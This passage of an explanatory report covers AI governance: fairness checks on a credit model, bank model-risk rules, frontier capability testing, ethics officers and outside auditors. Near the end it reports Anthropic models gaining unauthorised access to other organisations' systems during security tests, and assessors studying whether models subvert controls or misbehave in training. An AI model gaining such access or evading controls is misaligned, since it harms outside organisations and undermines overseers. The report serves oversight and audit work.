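| Repaid, but the model would have rejected them | 656 (8%) | 280 (35%) | 936 (10.4%) |
| Defaulted | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Defaulted, and the model would have rejected them | 600 (75%) | 160 (80%) | 760 (76%) |

Overall, the model passes both tests. But it would have rejected 35% of the short-history borrowers who repaid, more than four times the rate for everyone else. The average hides this because the group is small:

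(8,200 × 8% + 800 × 35%) ÷ 9,000 = 10.4%

On the phone app, short-history applicants might make up a quarter of those who would repay. The overall rate would then be 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 35%, or 14.75%, and the model would miss the lender's own pass mark. So even the model's overall pass applies only to the old mix of customers.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because with 800 borrowers the margin of error on the 35% is about three percentage points either way. With only 40 borrowers it would be about fifteen, and the validator would need more data to draw a firm conclusion.

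In this data, 20% of people with short histories defaulted, compared with about 9% of the others. The head of lending could fairly cite this as a reason for the model to reject more people with short histories overall, but the 35% counts only people who repaid. Even a well-built model would probably reject a higher share of good borrowers in a riskier group, so the lender has to decide how large a gap it will accept. Under the British principles, boards should set thresholds for acceptable performance and developers should keep inappropriate bias out of the data, but the principles give no figure for a case like this.

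The validator could recommend approval with limits on use. The model would score applicants with at least two years of history, and loan officers would decide on the rest. The lender would hold back the phone app until the developers had corrected the model and it had passed again. The validator would also check that the software the lender installs is the version that passed.

After launch, the lender tracks default rates, the mix of applicants and how often loan officers override the model. It can see which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. To estimate how many would have, it could lend to a small random sample of the people the model rejects and accept some losses.

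### What bank regulators have changed

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validators still examine a model's design, results and performance over time, and effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and influence. But the agencies have made it easier for banks to do less. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

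The agencies also now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This is sensible up to a point, since a separate department can do poor work, but an examiner can check how a bank is organised much more easily than how rigorous its reviews are.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several older documents that the agency withdrew at the same time, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they do not have to validate their models every year.

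The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to work out suitable controls from their general risk practices. A large bank can therefore find detailed advice there on validating a model that scores loan applications, but none on a chatbot that helps customers fill them in. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks.

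Generative models are harder to validate. A credit model's predictions can be checked against what later happens, but a chatbot can give two different, acceptable answers to the same question. The bank also usually rents the model from a vendor, who may update it after the bank has tested it. The OCC acknowledged in a spring 2026 report that the industry's approaches to validation were still evolving, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

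In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework that its examiners may use when reviewing generative and agentic AI. It adopts the term "Super Intelligence", from a recent executive order, for what most people call AI. Examiners focus more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, and more serious consequences may call for more independent validation. The framework creates no requirements for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

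Smaller banks may hear more about AI from state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The UK has kept a firmer version of the older approach. Its principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to models built with any technology.

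| | US guidance of 2026 | UK principles |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion |
| What counts as a model's output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output |
| Validators' position | Independent enough to stay objective | No stake in approval, separate reporting lines, access to the board |
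| Follow-up | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Yearly self-assessment, which goes to the board |

The British definition includes qualitative output, so it probably covers a language model that summarises a loan application for the person deciding on it. A bank would still have to work out how to validate the summaries.

British regulators made only small changes to the text in 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarify that a bank need not meet the principles to get permission for its own capital models. Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told ministers in an April letter that they planned to build on the principles during the year and would keep their technology-neutral approach under review. Most firms at their discussions saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though firms have an interest in avoiding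 them. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice.

### How frontier developers test their models

Frontier developers build the kind of model that the American guidance leaves out, and their safety teams have developed their own form of validation. Their frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones.

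To assess what a model can do, testers might give it hacking exercises or ask it to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. At OpenAI, staff write up the results in a capabilities report and describe the protections in a safeguards report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision.

Test results can be inconclusive, and a framework needs a rule for that case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Similarly, a bank validator who lacked data on borrowers with short credit histories could block the model's use for them until there was better evidence.

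When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests, results and safeguards. A risk report goes further, using such evidence to support a conclusion about how much danger remains. In its 2025 report on sabotage, which METR reviewed, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes risk reports regularly.

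The comparison with banking does not hold for outcome testing. A lender can check its model against thousands of past defaults, but a frontier developer has no set of past AI catastrophes to check against, so its testers have to infer the danger from exercises that resemble parts of an attack. A model might do well in the exercises and still be little use to a real attacker, or do badly because the testers didn't know how to bring out its full abilities.

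Testers at frontier developers may also be less separate from the people they check. Schuett complains that a model's builders often test it during training, a practice that would worry a bank supervisor. But the methods are new and few people know them well, so strict separation could leave a developer with independent testers who understand the model poorly.

### Central responsible AI offices

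Large companies that put AI into many products need someone to decide which to test most closely. Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules and review difficult cases. Under the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, from June 2022, product teams complete an impact assessment early in development and report "sensitive uses" to the office. These include systems that could cause injury, threaten human rights or affect someone's life opportunities, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

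The office shares testing with engineers in the product teams, who do much of the measurement, and with a separate AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. The work is spread out because the company has far too many products for one central team. As a result, the office relies on product teams to recognise and report sensitive uses.

Experts mostly favour this mixture of central and local work. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review asked twelve experts whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI. Only half agreed outright, but eleven described a central team setting standards and business units applying them. At Intel, for example, a council from several departments reviews projects throughout their life and trains the development teams. The panel is small and includes people who run such programmes, so its answers are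 better evidence of what practitioners think than of what works.

A central office that reviews every use of AI, including a spreadsheet assistant, will become a bottleneck, but one that reviews only recognised AI projects may miss a hiring tool that the personnel department bought as ordinary software. One panellist, Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, also warned that a single review procedure can be a poor fit for complex projects. According to the article's recommendations, a central team also needs clear decision rights, because without them it has responsibility but no authority.

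### Testers report to the managers who want the release

A testing team is part of management, which earns money when a product is released. Managers can influence the team's findings without ordering anyone to lie. In the earlier example, the head of lending only had to persuade the testers that a serious finding was "minor". Testers who depend on the same executive for their pay and promotion may learn to find fewer serious problems, or to describe them more gently.

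Banks usually address this by separating the reporting lines. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to report through a different chain from developers and model owners, and suggests separate incentives. A lender could have its validators report to the chief risk officer and leave loan volumes out of their bonuses. The head of lending could still dispute a finding, but couldn't punish the person who made it. Both chains usually meet at the chief executive, though, so separation protects testers better against a department head than against a company determined to launch.

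For that situation, British validators should also have access to the board or its committees. Written dissent makes this access more useful. If the validator's original rating stays on file, with the name of whoever overruled it and the reason, the board can see the disagreement, and so can an internal auditor a year later. An executive may also hesitate to overrule a finding when the record will show who did it.

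Setting thresholds before anyone knows the result limits the pressure to pass a model. Suppose the lender had required that no group's rate of wrongful rejection exceed twice the rate for other borrowers. With rates of 35% and 8%, the model would have failed, and the head of lending would have had to ask openly for an exception. Without such a rule, the head of lending could cite the overall rate of 10.4% and say that the model passed.

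But a threshold only covers what the company thought to measure. If the testers divide borrowers by age instead of length of credit history, the gap between groups may look much smaller. A developer can also choose an easy test, or change a threshold when a model comes close to it. The testers therefore need some say over which tests the company runs, and a record of when anyone changed a threshold.

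Exceptions are another weak point. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need, and recommends limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. This is reasonable when an old model has failed and the bank needs a replacement within days. But the manager who wants the launch often decides what is urgent, so someone outside the business line should approve the exception and set an end date.

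## The case for an AI ethics officer

The validator in the last example could measure how often the lender's model wrongly rejected people with short credit histories, but someone else had to decide how many of these errors the lender would accept. Those who favour an AI ethics officer want one named person to answer for decisions like this.

At most companies, several departments share responsibility for AI. When a company buys a hiring tool, the personnel department picks it, lawyers read the contract, the privacy office checks what happens to applicants' data, and a manager sets the start date. If the tool treats older applicants unfairly, all of them can truthfully say they did their part. BSI, a standards and certification company, finds that accountability for AI is fragmented in most organisations, which makes it unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. Alspach (2026), in *Every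 Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, quotes Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture, who thinks every organisation needs one responsible executive who reviews AI risks daily and regularly discusses them with the board. Whelan is mainly worried about cybersecurity, but supporters of ethics officers make the same argument about social harms.

An ethics officer can also get involved before there is anything to test. In Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that when someone proposes a project, the officer should set out what would make the system acceptable and bring in people it could harm. Before launch, the officer should have a say in whether the system meets those requirements. A bad idea is easier to drop at the proposal stage than after a year's work, when the team will have strong reasons to defend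 it.

The officer can also ask whether the company should build the system at all. Suppose the lender wants a model that identifies customers so short of money that they would accept a higher interest rate. The model could be accurate, well documented and work equally well for every ethnic group. A validator would find it fit for its purpose, and an auditor would object only if the lender's policies already prohibited such a product. An ethics officer could object to the purpose itself. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed ethics staff at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, and several described a problem for which the right solution was not to use AI.

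### Forms of the role

The job exists in several forms. The table shows typical arrangements, though companies differ a lot.

| Form | Main duties | Usually reports to | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive ethics officer | Sets policy, advises on or decides the hardest cases | Chief executive or board | Own team and budget |
| Responsible AI lead | Reviews projects, runs impact assessments, trains product teams | Chief data, information or risk officer | Small team, with product teams paying for extra work |
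| Privacy officer who inherits the job | Adds bias and other AI risks to existing privacy reviews | Head of legal or top management | Existing privacy staff |
| Ethics committee | Sets policy, advises on or decides high-stakes cases | Senior executives or board | Members' time |

Few companies have an executive with "ethics" in the title. One exception is Salesforce, a business software company, where Paula Goldman became the first chief ethical and humane use officer in 2019. Purcell says that companies tend to avoid the word "ethics" because people disagree about what is right, even within one country. Companies prefer "responsible AI" or "AI governance". In 2025 Natasha Crampton was Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and IBM Consulting had a global leader for trustworthy AI.

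Anthropic created a related post, the responsible scaling officer, to oversee its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, so this officer's duties are narrower than those of an officer who also handles unfairness and other social harms.

Privacy officers often end up responsible for AI ethics because staff already bring them awkward questions about data. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Management Structures and Functions*, interviewed and surveyed companies between 2017 and 2019. Most of the companies they interviewed had given the job to a privacy manager, more by default than by deliberate choice. One manager called the privacy team the "de facto ethics team". Almost 90% of the companies surveyed had a chief privacy officer, but only 17% had a data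 ethics officer, and the sample probably overrepresented companies that took the subject seriously.

This habit has lasted. Computer Weekly cites a survey for Dastra, a company that sells privacy software, in which 51% of organisations saw AI compliance as a job for their data protection officer. Purcell doubts that these officers know enough about AI. A company that rents a model from a vendor needs someone who can ask how the vendor trained and evaluated it, and most privacy lawyers have never had to ask those questions.

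A committee can bring in more kinds of expertise than a single officer. In Hirsch and colleagues' survey, 33% of companies used a committee or similar body for formal reviews. Members typically came from the legal, privacy, security, communications, data and engineering departments, and from the business unit whose project was under review. In companies with both an officer and a committee, the committee usually took the highest-stakes cases. One team had hired philosophers because its lawyers looked at the legal implications and its engineers wanted something that worked fast.

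Specialists disagree about how much power a committee should have. Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner wants it only to advise, because project managers who expect to lose control will keep their dilemmas to themselves. Bola Rotibi of CCS Insight, another research firm, wants governance authority, channels for escalating problems, and consequences for ignoring advice. The power to cancel projects may discourage staff from reporting problems, but without it the committee may be unable to act on the problems it hears about. A company could reduce this conflict by letting staff consult the committee informally early on and requiring its approval only for high-stakes systems.

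An ethics officer needs a budget as much as a title. An officer who suspects that a model treats a group unfairly may need new data, better labels or an engineer's time to find out. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff without money for this tried to persuade product teams to pay. A product manager could block an inquiry by saying that the budget was spent.

### A survey of 351 organisations

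*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) surveyed 351 organisations in six world regions to find out how common these jobs are. Of these organisations, 37% were in Europe and 22% in North America. Banks, insurers and other financial firms were the largest group, at 19%. About 73% of the organisations already used AI, and another 14% planned to within 18 months. The respondents were senior managers with some responsibility for AI, data, risk or a related area.

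The paper gives the share of organisations with each role by region. Combined, the regional figures come to these totals:

| Role | Organisations | Share of 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI lead | 99 | 28% |
| AI governance committee or ethics board | 93 | 26% |
| AI risk or compliance officer | 45 | 13% |
| Chief AI officer | 39 | 11% |
| AI ethics officer | 23 | 7% |
| Algorithmic auditor | 8 | 2% |

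Ethics officers were rare in every region. North America had only two among 76 organisations, but 41% of them had a responsible AI lead, the highest share of any region. Some of these leads probably do an ethics officer's job under the more common title.

The survey also covered the most senior AI governance role in each organisation, whatever its title. Of the 284 organisations that answered, 95 placed it at vice-president or director level and only 22 in the top executive team. About a fifth said it reported to the chief executive or the board. Another 28% did not know whom it reported to, although the researchers had chosen respondents who should know how their organisation governed AI.

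Only 58 of 285 organisations, or 20%, said their AI governance role could approve or veto AI systems. Another 40% described the role as advisory but influential. A third said it was limited to documentation and compliance or was purely symbolic. The survey had no question about budgets, but 47% of those who answered the question on resources had a team of at least two people. These figures cover every kind of AI governance role, so they don't show how many of the 23 ethics officers had a veto or a team.

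The totals are rough estimates at best. The researchers looked for organisations through company websites, job advertisements and professional networks, and asked respondents to pass the survey on. They counted recruiting for an AI governance post as one reason to include an organisation, which probably makes these roles look more common than they are. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers.

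Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. Thirty-nine organisations had a chief AI officer, but only 22 had their most senior role in the top executive team. The paper's later analysis implies that about 214 organisations had at least one formal role, yet 284 answered the question about how senior that role was. Some respondents may have counted an ordinary manager whose work includes AI.

Digital Journal's *The Chief AI Officer rush is an ownership question* (2026) reports that three in four organisations now have a chief AI officer, compared with 11% in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* Much of this gap probably comes from differences in who answered and how they understood the title, though the post may also have spread quickly. Chief AI officers are usually appointed to increase the use of AI, so neither figure is much evidence of attention to ethics.

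### What people in these jobs report

Researchers have been interviewing ethics staff since the late 2010s. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies in or near Silicon Valley for *Owning Ethics* (2019). Nearly all said their jobs existed mainly because of outside pressure, such as the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. They had trouble working out where in the company they belonged, since the legal, policy, safety and research departments already did related work. Some also felt their employers cared more about being seen to make an effort than about the results.

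Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it on top of their official job. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to go into use. The researchers then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one resulting recommendation was that people at different levels of a company should be able to veto a system.

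Few of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed in their later study, 21 of whom focused on responsible AI, had such a power. Their co-workers were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted anything that could delay a launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. One director, who did not work on ethics, had never consulted the company's fairness team and saw no need to, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in the company's algorithms.

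Ethics staff relied on charm and persuasion. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach often worked, but it depended on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupted. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left a company after realising that they might have to tell a team to cancel a launch, or even become a whistleblower, with no protection.

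These three studies describe the years before most companies used generative AI, and conditions have changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Before about 2023, responsible AI mostly depended on individual enthusiasts. Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and, in some companies, documentation duties that count towards staff performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that their field now took AI ethics more seriously.

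The lack of support has been more persistent. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This total covers the whole period, so it can't show whether support has improved, but some studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe staff who had time for only superficial bias checks. The review also finds that managers often resist responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch, much as Ali and colleagues reported.

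Resistance also comes from engineers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is a study of a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. The researchers planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but after sitting in on meetings in 2023, they concluded that the bigger problem was that many staff didn't want to engage with them. A better checklist would therefore not have helped an ethics officer there much.

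These studies are good evidence of what ethics staff experience, but they provide little evidence of how much harm the staff prevent. People who agree to an interview about obstacles may have faced more of them than most, although Ali and colleagues found that many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which has a large responsible AI programme, but they are critical of the industry.

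### The data protection officer as a model

The protected post of data protection officer, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created, is the closest legal model for an independent ethics officer. The interviewee who feared having to blow the whistle without protection would have been safer in that post.

Article 37 requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. Companies must also appoint one if their core business involves regularly and systematically monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and must have expert knowledge of data protection.

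Article 38 protects the officer's position:

- The company must involve the officer in every data protection issue properly and in good time.
- It must provide the resources the officer needs, including access to personal data and to the operations that use it.
- It may not give the officer instructions on how to carry out the role.
- It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
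- The officer may have other duties, but the company must ensure that they cause no conflict of interests.

Under Article 39, the officer advises the company and its staff on the law, monitors whether they follow it, advises on impact assessments and deals with the regulator. The officer does not decide what the company does with personal data, and the company remains responsible for any breach of the law.

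The EU Court of Justice examined conflicts of interest in the X-FAB Dresden case (C-453/21). The data protection officer at X-FAB, a German chipmaker, also chaired the works council, which represents employees. In December 2017 the company removed the officer from the data protection post at the request of the regional regulator, which considered the two positions incompatible. The officer sued, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU court to interpret the GDPR.

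In February 2023 the EU court ruled that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how personal data is processed. National courts have to judge this case by case, considering the company's structure and rules. The court also allowed countries to go further than the GDPR and require a just cause for any dismissal, as long as this doesn't keep someone in the post who can't do the job independently. In June 2023 the German court upheld the dismissal. A works council decides which employee data it needs and how to use it, so its chair, as data protection officer, would have had to monitor decisions they had helped make.

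Applied to AI, this test would rule out several convenient appointments. A chief AI officer decides what the company uses AI for, so could not judge those uses independently. The head of lending could not be the ethics officer for credit models. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as responsible scaling officer would also look doubtful, because the person who oversees the safety policy also helps to direct the research it restricts. However, the GDPR does not govern that post, and a senior scientist has knowledge and influence that an outsider would lack.

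The test also shows a conflict within the role that supporters of an ethics officer propose. They want one person to shape a system from the start, help decide whether to launch it and answer for the outcome. Someone who helps make the decision can't also give an independent opinion on it. A data protection officer is independent largely because other people make the decisions. A company that gives its data protection officer the final say over AI projects could therefore break the GDPR, since approving a credit model can mean deciding how the company uses applicants' data.

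Companies can instead divide the job between two people. An executive makes the decision and answers for it, while an ethics officer advises from the design stage onwards, with the protections of Article 38 written into their contract. An executive who rejects the advice records the reason. This arrangement loses some of the appeal of having one responsible person, but it fits the Three Lines Model better, and both people know what they are accountable for.

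An officer can have legal protection and still lack influence. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reported on a survey that drew more than 17,000 responses. More than five years after the GDPR took effect, some data protection officers still lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management.

### Is the role for show?

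Ryan Mangan, founder of the technology company EfficientEther, told Computer Weekly that without a seat among the top executives and a real veto, an ethics lead risks being "just another mid-tier badge". Some evidence supports this. The 2026 survey found a veto in only a fifth of the organisations that answered, and ethics staff have complained for years that managers bring them in late and overrule them. Some ethics and safety staff have also lost their jobs after disputes with their employers.

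An ethics officer without power can do more harm than no officer at all, by creating the same false sense of security that critics see in the Three Lines Model. Ali and colleagues found product teams that tried to hand all the ethics work to ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. Buytendijk warns against letting the rest of the organisation think that the ethics officer is responsible for making the right decisions.

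Supporters reply that companies should give the role more power instead of abolishing it. They can also point out that an officer's successes are hard to see. As Metcalf and colleagues noted, companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. If an officer persuades the lender to drop its model for finding desperate customers, the public will probably never hear of it. So a lack of public successes is only weak evidence that ethics officers achieve nothing.

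Buytendijk offers more direct evidence. Gartner asked advisory boards how often companies failed to follow their recommendations, and the boards answered essentially never. However, the boards were describing their own influence, and a board that wants to be heard may avoid recommending anything executives would refuse.

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, has both followed and overridden the advice of its ethics board. It set up the board, made up of outside experts, in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 most of the board voted against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones anyway. Nine members publicly resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

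A director or regulator who wants to know whether an ethics officer matters could ask which projects the officer's advice changed, delayed or stopped, and in which cases someone overruled it. An officer who has reviewed two hundred projects and never changed one is probably there for show, because the more projects an officer reviews, the less likely it is that all of them were fine.

### An officer's opinion is not a test result

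An ethics officer can suggest which groups a credit model might harm, but even a powerful officer needs someone to run the model to find out how often it wrongly rejects people in those groups. If a regulator asks for proof that the lender tested the model properly, the officer's signature adds little to the test results.

An ethics officer may think of groups of people that the testers would otherwise leave out, and can help with choices that statistics can't settle. Ali and colleagues describe engineers who, when given a fairness toolkit, asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%. There was often no legal standard or agreed answer, so someone had to work out what fairness meant for that product and defend the choice.

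The officer has to understand the measurements to do this. Purcell points out that an ordinary data scientist may not know which questions to ask about fairness, but Deng and colleagues report that people whose job is responsible AI often lack the necessary technical training. In a 2023 study they cite, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair. An ethics officer who can't recognise this may approve unfair systems in good faith.

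An officer therefore needs a testing team, or at least the money to hire one for particular projects. Judging a model's purpose is an exception, because it doesn't require test results. If the lender should not be looking for desperate customers at all, the officer can say so before anyone tests how well the model finds them.

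## The case for outside auditors

Ethics officers, testers and internal auditors can do honest work, but they are paid by the company they examine. A regulator reading their reports cannot easily tell careful work from work that managers have softened. Supporters of outside auditors conclude that no internal arrangement can convince a regulator by itself.

Suppose the lender's internal auditors report that every credit model passed validation. To rely on this, the regulator has to believe that the auditors saw all the files and would have reported a failure. The lender can offer documents as proof, but it wrote them itself. A regulator has most reason to worry when the whole company gains from a bad product. Reporting to the board protects the auditors from the head of lending, but the directors answer to owners who profit from the loans.

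An outside auditor can read a company's secret material and publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* rejects the alternative of publishing everything and letting readers judge for frontier developers, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders can also look inside several companies and compare them, which an internal auditor can't do. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger from misaligned AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

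Preparing for an outside review can itself expose a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in August staff collecting transcripts for a review by METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This is a single case, and Anthropic's own staff found the incident, but they might not have looked there without the METR review.

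### What a frontier AI audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. By this definition, testing a chatbot's defences with only public access is not auditing.

The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. It also covers the whole company, including models that only employees use. An auditor who tested only the public version of a model might find that it refuses dangerous requests but miss that hundreds of employees can use a version without those safeguards.

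The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor still takes on trust | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Enough to test a particular system, plus information the company supplies | Most of the company's statements | Baseline for frontier AI now |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including enough to rerun some evaluations and check how staff made decisions | Fewer statements, though the auditor can't rule out deliberate deception | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
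| AAL-3 | Deep access across the company's systems and processes | Very little | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would change the conclusion | Almost nothing | Not yet feasible |

Depending on their level of access, outside auditors can examine a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of decisions, and can interview staff.

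The argument for outside auditors supports AAL-2 much more strongly than AAL-1. A regulator who relies on an AAL-1 audit is still relying mostly on the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point because it matches the best current practice, and few organisations could do more. Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in outside auditing, since they work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI systems.

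### Checking a company against its own safety framework

An auditor needs a standard to judge a company against, and frontier AI has few agreed ones. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the developer's own safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed theirs.

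Homewood and colleagues distinguish these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A developer could follow a lax framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Compliance is easier to judge, though, because the developer has already written down what it will do.

The reviewer can begin by turning the framework into a list of controls. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model above some capability threshold until safeguards are in place. The reviewer might look for a dated evaluation, a safeguards report and an executive's approval, and check that all three came before the release. If the framework calls only for "appropriate" safeguards, the reviewer and the company first have to agree on what counts as appropriate.

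The paper describes versions of the review that differ greatly in value. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts. The company announces only that a review took place, and it does not delay any release to wait for the result. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this version. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts conduct a review every year using interviews, internal records and technical data. The company publishes a summary and delays some releases until it complies in key areas.

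Employees may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. Rival developers would also benefit, because some frameworks, including Meta's and OpenAI's, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. A developer with good evidence that its rivals follow their own rules has less reason to relax its own precautions.

The main danger of outside review is a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers as carefully as new employees, logging every file they open and giving each reviewer only part of the material.

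### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged frontier developers to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

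EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with two of them to METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

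| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
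| Limits on publication | Some redactions | Redactions of confidential information, and a rule on what staff say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

The rule on publishing what staff say is unusual. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

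METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

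In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

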